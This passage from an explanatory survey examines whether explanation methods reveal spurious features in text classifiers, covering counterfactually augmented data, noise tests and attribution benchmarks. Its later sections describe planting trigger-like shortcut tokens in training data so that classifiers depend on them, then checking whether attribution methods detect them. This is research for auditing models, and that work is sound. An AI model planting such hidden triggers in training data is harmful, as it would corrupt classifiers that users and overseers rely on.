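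The same method did not help with sentence pairs. With ELECTRA, another pretrained model, the F1 score on matched MNLI fell from 86.5 to 77.1. Katakkar and colleagues offer an explanation that also applies to the noise test. People highlighted 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, compared with 80% in the sentence pairs. A word like "amazing" nearly always counts as praise, but a word that supports entailment in one pair may support contradiction in another. A classifier for sentence pairs therefore has no fixed set of reliable words to learn, and replacing the highlighted words mostly removes information about the individual pair.

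Human highlights can even strengthen a spurious clue. In SNLI, word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis is a clue to entailment. Katakkar and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of distinct words that the two sentences have in common. It averaged 0.25 for entailment and 0.16 for contradiction over all words, but 0.30 and 0.09 over only the highlighted words, so the clue is stronger for a classifier that reads only the highlights.

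Sentiment words don't always stay associated with the same label across datasets either. Of the individual words that people highlighted in the film reviews and that also occur in Yelp reviews, 65% were still more common under the same label. For Amazon reviews, the figure was 48%, no better than chance. This must be partly because people highlight whole phrases, which include many words with no sentiment of their own.

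### When spurious clues hold in the new domain

The prediction about new domains depends on which domain one chooses. In the linear model, suppose the link from $z$ to $x_2$ doesn't reverse but only weakens, from 1 to some value $c$. The error of the predictor that uses both features is then

$$1.72 - 0.16c + 0.04c^2$$

The predictor that uses only $\tilde{x}_1$ has an error of 1.67 for any $c$, so dropping the spurious feature reduces the error only if $c$ is below about 0.37. If half of the original link remains, replacing the spurious feature entirely with noise raises the error from 1.65 to 1.67.

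Kaushik and colleagues recognise that noise may not improve accuracy where a spurious clue still works, so a failed prediction is hard to interpret. If replacing the unmarked words lowers accuracy on Amazon, those words may have contained reliable evidence, or spurious evidence that works for product reviews. Testing in several domains helps because the same spurious clue is unlikely to work in all of them, but no number of domains can rule that out.

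If accuracy in several new domains falls sharply when the chosen words are removed but changes little when the other words are removed, that type of classifier needs the chosen words to do well beyond its original source. The words that workers edited in film reviews meet this standard with the SVM. The words that people highlighted come close with Longformer but not with the SVM, which lost 16.9 points on Yelp without the highlighted words and 14.6 without the others. This test shows only whether the words are useful evidence for the task. Finding out whether a given classifier used them requires testing that classifier.

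### Later uses and alternatives

At least one later paper used a weaker form of the test. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) generates label-flipping edits automatically, so it first has to find the words to change. It selects the words with the largest gradients in a RoBERTa classifier, using only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. To check this selection, the researchers masked a growing share of either the selected words or the other words in SNLI pairs, then trained BERT on the masked pairs. Accuracy fell faster when the selected words were masked, both on SNLI and on out-of-domain and specially difficult pairs. They conclude that the selection is valid.

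This seems to conflict with the poor result for gradients in 2020, but the two experiments used different tasks and took gradients from different models, and one masked words while the other replaced them with random ones. Kaushik and colleagues also didn't try gradients on sentence pairs. The later check is weaker too, because it shows only that the selected words matter more than the others, which would be true of any strong clue that partly survives a change of domain. The original test also compares the damage in the training domain with the damage in other domains, and that comparison should reveal a spurious clue.

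Another result suggests that the gradient-selected words were little better than random words as places to edit. Wen and colleagues trained a language model to fill randomly placed gaps so that a different label would apply. It flipped the label 34.1% of the time when the gaps were at the gradient-selected words and 32.2% when they were at random words. The rate reached 68.6% only after they trained the model on gaps at the selected words and penalised it for restoring the original wording.

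*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) keeps the causal reasoning but doesn't use new domains. It assumes that once the causal words are known, neither spurious words nor noise add information about the label. Removing either should therefore leave the label's probabilities unchanged, while removing the causal words should change them. The method trains a model to select words by how much the prediction changes when they are removed, so spurious words should score no higher than noise. This avoids having to choose a test domain. But the same assumption failed in the linear model once $x_1$ became noisy. A network that processes the causal words imperfectly can still predict better by using spurious ones, and removing those will then change its prediction.

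Much work on selecting evidence still uses human judgement as the standard. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), for example, reports the precision of the selected words against human rationales, which measures plausibility. The noise test is at least an attempt to measure an observable consequence instead of agreement with people.

*UNMASK* (2026) takes the step that the noise test leaves out, by leaving the classifier as it is. It collects texts that contain a suspected spurious feature, edits the feature out of each one, and checks that it has gone. Then it compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after:

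$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

Under this method, a classifier counts as exploiting a feature if the average $\Delta p$ is significantly below zero. To test the classifier that relies on "horror", one would rewrite horror reviews without the genre and measure whether "negative" becomes less likely. The test doesn't involve retraining, so the result applies to the original classifier, but it is only as reliable as the edits. By default, the method removes several suspected features together when they occur in the same text, so part of the change in probability may come from removing another feature.

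## Do explanations show whether a classifier relies on spurious features?

CAD has a mixed record on accuracy in new domains. Its supporters also claim that it makes classifiers rely less on spurious features. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained sentiment, sexism and hate speech classifiers with and without CAD. To look for this change, they used explanations to compare the words that most influenced each classifier's predictions.

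Both training sets for a task were the same size, so edited texts replaced some of the originals. Edits made up half of the CAD training set for sentiment and hate speech. They made up a quarter for sexism, where the available edits only turned sexist texts into harmless ones. The researchers kept edited texts out of the test sets, because CAD-trained models tend to do well on them. These are the average F1 scores over the two labels, for BERT and for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight:

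| Task and classifier | Same source, originals only | Same source, CAD | New source, originals only | New source, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
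| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

CAD lowered every score on the original source and raised every score on the new one. One would expect this if CAD had weakened clues that work only in the original source, but the scores don't show which clues those were.

### What the word lists showed

Sen and colleagues based their main comparison on logistic regression because its weights can be read directly, without a separate explanation method. The sentiment classifier's most influential words again included "romance" and "horror" when it was trained without CAD, but nearly all were evaluative, such as "great" and "boring", when it was trained with CAD. In the sexism classifier, "football" fell from fourth place to nineteenth with CAD.

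They also measured what share of each classifier's top words were "core" words, meaning words that really express sentiment, sexism or hate. When they took the core words from dictionaries of sentiment words, gendered words and slurs, CAD-trained classifiers had the higher share. They then tried a list of 100 words that were frequent in both sources and predicted the label in the new one. With that list, the gap was much smaller for sentiment and sexism, and for hate speech the classifier trained without CAD had the higher share once they counted enough top words. The second list is messy (it includes "elvis" and "spanish"), but it has the advantage of being based on which words are predictive in the new source.

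A bigger problem with the dictionary list is that it counts any gendered word as good evidence of sexism. The weight of "women" rose from 3.67 to 6.08 with CAD, and this counted as progress, although a post can mention women without being sexist. The edits probably caused the rise, since about 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport", so the word "females" is enough to identify the sexist version in that pair.

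The CAD-trained classifier's strongest evidence that a text was harmless included "people", "person", "adults", "grownups" and "elders". Editors seem to have used these words to replace "women" or "men". If so, CAD weakened the football shortcut but created a new one. Sen and colleagues didn't mark spurious words on the harmless side, because it is hard to say which words should indicate that a text is not sexist.

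### Why the argument can become circular

The conclusion that CAD reduces reliance on spurious words depends on trusting the explanations. Someone else might assume that CAD works and treat the improved word lists as proof that the explanation method is faithful. Either argument can be reasonable alone, but the same comparison can't support both. Using the lists as evidence about the classifier requires separate evidence that the explanation method is faithful.

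A logistic regression classifier's weights show how it relies on each word, because increasing a word's input value by one changes the log-odds of the label by exactly that word's weight. A large weight on a rare word still affects few predictions, however. Explanations of BERT have no such guarantee. In an exploratory test with Integrated Gradients, Sen and colleagues found similar trends for sentiment and sexism, but a much smaller difference between the classifiers. BERT may have relied less on spurious words to begin with, or Integrated Gradients may have missed some of the reliance. The researchers caution against firm conclusions.

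*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that a method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in arbitrarily different ways when the feature changes. In particular, a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. The result applies to methods, such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model.

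The higher F1 scores in new domains aren't conclusive evidence that the classifier relies less on the suspect words either. CAD also changes the mix of labels and the variety of training texts, so the scores could improve for reasons unrelated to those words.

### Changing only the suspect word

A more direct check, like the one in *UNMASK*, changes only the suspect word and measures how the prediction moves. No explanation method is involved. Suppose two classifiers give these invented reviews the following probabilities of being negative, first as written and then with "crime" in place of "horror":

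| Review | Ordinary, "horror" | Ordinary, "crime" | CAD-trained, "horror" | CAD-trained, "crime" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A horror film with a fine cast. | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| This horror film is too long. | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| I watched a horror film on Friday. | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The average fall is (0.20 + 0.14 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.18 for the ordinary classifier and 0.01 for the CAD-trained one. So CAD reduced the reliance on "horror", and we can check explanation methods against this result. A method that gives "horror" an average score of 0.17 for the ordinary classifier and 0.02 for the CAD-trained one gets both right. A method that gives 0.03 and 0.02 misses the ordinary classifier's reliance, and one that gives 0.17 and 0.16 wrongly attributes reliance to the CAD-trained classifier.

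If the CAD-trained classifier's probabilities had also fallen by 0.18 on average, the scores of 0.17 and 0.02 would look just as encouraging, but the score of 0.02 would be wrong.

The check has its own weaknesses. "Crime" may have associations of its own, so it is better to try several replacements. If a review also mentions zombies, changing "horror" alone may have no effect, because "zombies" also indicates the genre. An explanation method that scores words by swapping them will match the check's results almost automatically. Similarly, the methods that Pham and colleagues tested did best when the test removed words the same way the methods did.

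Sometimes there is no single word to swap, for example when the suspect feature is the gender or race of the person a text describes. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, instead change the vector that a network such as BERT computes from the text. They find the part of the vector from which a linear model can predict the attribute, and replace it with the value they would expect for the other group, given the rest of the vector, which they leave unchanged. To check the method, they compare the classifier's response to the changed vector with its response to texts in which someone has changed the attribute.

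### A failure that the word lists predicted

The rising weight of words like "women" suggests a testable prediction. CAD-trained classifiers should wrongly flag more harmless posts that mention women or minorities. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested this on posts containing such words from a new source, and on HateCheck, a collection of test cases written to probe hate-speech detectors. These are the shares of harmless texts that each classifier wrongly flagged:

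| Task and classifier | New source, originals only | New source, CAD | HateCheck, originals only | HateCheck, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The share rose in seven of eight comparisons, even though CAD improved the F1 score in all eight. The exception was BERT on the hate-speech cases of HateCheck, where CAD helped it recognise friendly statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". The researchers think the variety of the hate-speech edits may explain this.

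This is a good example of an explanation pointing to a failure that overall scores hid, but it doesn't prove that the identity words caused all the errors. CAD-trained classifiers also missed fewer sexist or hateful texts in all eight comparisons, so they may have been more likely to flag any text. Replacing "women" with another word in the harmless posts would help to distinguish between these two possible causes.

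### Shortcuts planted in text

One can also plant a clue in the training data, confirm that the classifier uses it, and see which explanation methods find it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for sentiment and toxicity classifiers:

1. Choose a shortcut, such as one invented token that marks label 0 and another that marks label 1.
2. Insert the tokens at random positions in copies of real texts, and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates. The copies make the training set 20% larger.
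3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. If only the first classifier has learned the shortcut, explain its predictions and count how many shortcut tokens are at the top of each ranking.

The classifiers trained with shortcuts got at least 99.7% of the texts in step 4 right, while those trained on the original data got 50%. On ordinary texts, training with shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so the classifiers trained this way would have seemed fine in a normal test.

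Two of the three shortcuts involve a pair of tokens. In one, the label token counts only if a certain other token is also present. In the other, the order of two tokens determines the label. For a shortcut of $k$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of shortcut tokens among the top } k}{k}$$

averaged over the test texts. These are the results on IMDb reviews, which are about 200 tokens long:

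| Explanation method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
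| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The first two methods use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn a vector into one number. If a word's gradient were (3, −3), its length would be about 4.2, but the mean of its components would be 0, so the word would seem irrelevant if we used the mean. Using the length works best for BERT, but with the LSTM it finds only about one of the two tokens in a pair. Gradient times input is perfect on the LSTM's one-token shortcut but poor when context matters, so passing the easiest test is weak evidence that a method will pass harder ones.

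An explanation method's settings matter as much as the choice of method. For BERT's one-token shortcut, Integrated Gradients scores 0.99 with a baseline of MASK tokens but 0.28 with a baseline of padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. A researcher who used the wrong baseline could easily conclude that a classifier had no shortcut.

LIME can replace words with MASK or with UNK, the token for unknown words. BERT had encountered UNK during fine-tuning, but not MASK. With 3,000 altered copies per explanation, UNK gave higher precision in seven of nine tests. The largest difference was on SST-2 with the token-in-context shortcut, where precision was 0.88 with UNK and 0.62 with MASK. No other difference exceeded 0.08. Bastings and colleagues suspect that UNK did better because it was familiar to BERT. The result is evidence for Hase and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar inputs, and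 it comes from a test where the right answer is known. But the two tokens may differ in other ways, and planting the same shortcuts in a Standard model and a CT model would be a stronger experiment.

The results come from one training run per setting, and the shortcuts are unusually clear-cut. An invented token that always determines the label should be easier to find than "horror", which only makes one label more likely. Still, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that this procedure shows what the model relies on, which human rationales can't do.

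### Making the classifier need the shortcut

A classifier may ignore a planted clue if other evidence is good enough. For example, it might diagnose cancer from real medical signs and never use a watermark on the X-ray. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) prevent this by weakening the other evidence. With two labels, they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a clue that matches the resulting label. Without the clue, expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of $r$ and $1-r$. At $r = 0.5$ the original text doesn't help predict the label, so a classifier that gets 97% right must be using the clue.

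Researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention then classified over 97% of reviews correctly. Although these articles were the only words useful for predicting the label, they received just 8.6% of the attention, while making up 7.9% of the text. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

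In the next experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the useless ones in the first half received 12.6%. These weights would not help a reader tell the useful articles from the useless ones.

Select-predict models, which classify a text from a selection of its words, nearly always selected the articles in the first experiment. In the second, they sometimes selected useless articles and missed useful ones. The predictor also may not use every word it receives.

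SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of five methods on photographs of birds. On average, it assigned 69% of its scores to the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. For classifiers that depended almost entirely on the region, the figure should have been close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method on a model that they know uses a particular feature before applying the method to a real classifier.

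### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Even a faithful explanation might not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a visible tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

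They then measured reliance from behaviour alone. They added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class associated with the signal. More than 85% switched for a "spurious" model, and fewer than 10% for a "normal" model.

The explanations were heatmaps, which show the importance of each pixel. For images with a tag, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity with a maximum of 1. These are the scores for dog photographs:

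| Explanation method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp (keeps only positive gradient signals) | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A good method would score high in the first column and low in the second. Plain gradients instead matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it. A visible tag may get a high score simply because it stands out in the image. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on blur.

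In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Half weren't told that the model might rely on spurious signals. In that group, the median rating for a spurious model was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none, so explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. In the informed group, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which tests whether a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. That result makes sense because TCAV tests the suspect feature directly, while people have to notice it themselves in a heatmap.

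Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain useful information that people don't notice. They trained a network to predict from an explanation whether the model being explained relied on a spurious signal, then tested it on new models. On images of simple shapes, the network was right for 80% of heatmaps when the planted signal was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It even worked on images without the signal if they belonged to the class associated with that signal.

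They also question the similarity measure. In an artificial test, random heatmaps scored 0.965 out of 1, so small differences like those in the table above deserve little weight. But their own detector learned from models with the same planted signal. To use such a detector, someone would already need to suspect the signal and train models with it, unless a detector trained on one signal can recognise another, which their results don't establish.

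### Explanation scores on out-of-domain texts

If a classifier relies on clues that fail in a new domain, one might hope that sufficiency and comprehensiveness would get worse there. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* tested this with BERT and six collections of reviews, and often found better scores in new domains. The study reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, and rescales both measures by how far confidence falls when the whole text is blank. These are the sufficiency scores for a classifier trained on Yelp, on Yelp itself and on SST, the collection of film-review sentences behind SST-2:

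| How the words were chosen | Yelp | SST | Lead over random, Yelp | Lead over random, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.23 | 0.41 | – | – |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| DeepLift (compares network activity with a baseline) | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

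Every score rose, but each method's advantage over randomly chosen words shrank. On SST, Integrated Gradients did no better than picking words at random. Without the random baseline that the study recommends, its higher score would have made it seem much more faithful than before.

This pattern doesn't always hold. When the same Yelp classifier was tested on IMDb, the random score fell to 0.18 and the lead of attention times its gradient grew to 0.16. But random words had higher comprehensiveness in the new domain in 10 of 12 comparisons, so part of the apparent improvement often doesn't come from the explanation.

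Rescaling could contribute to this. Suppose removing some words lowers confidence by 0.10 on both familiar and new texts. Suppose also that removing every word lowers it by 0.40 on familiar texts but only 0.20 on new ones, because the classifier was less confident about them initially. Rescaled comprehensiveness is then 0.25 on familiar texts and 0.50 on new ones. The altered new texts are also out-of-distribution in two ways, since they come from a new domain and have missing words.

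Attention times its gradient beat random selection in every comparison, often by a wide margin. That makes it the most promising of the five methods by this measure, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that the classifier had learned to use reliable evidence.

### Newer models and weaker shortcuts

Recent experiments vary how strongly the planted clue predicts the label, which makes the clue more like real spurious features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes image classifiers trained with the same patch on a growing share of dog photographs. As that share rose, the classifiers correctly classified fewer ship photographs that had the patch, and a larger share of the pixels that the explanations marked as most important fell inside the patch.

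Other methods did worse in a similar test. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes image classifiers trained with a coloured block on between 0% and 100% of each class's images. As the classifiers rely more on the block, explanations should give less importance to the real contents of the image. The correlation between TCAV's scores and the change in the classifiers' behaviour was only 0.27 on one image collection, and on another it was in the wrong direction, at −0.42.

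For text, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a method that finds the attention heads (the network units that move information between words) whose output favours one label, and traces that output back to individual words. It uses two older explanation methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME, as baselines.

It is not yet known whether the rankings from BERT and LSTMs hold for large language models. The best hint is Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's result for Gemma-2b, where the size of the gradient also beat Integrated Gradients, but they planted no shortcut and so had no known answer to compare with. The rankings changed so much between BERT and an LSTM that the best method for BERT may not be the best for a much larger model. The dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend is feasible when a developer can fine-tune the model. For a model available only through an online service, changing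 the suspect word and comparing the answers may be the only practical test.
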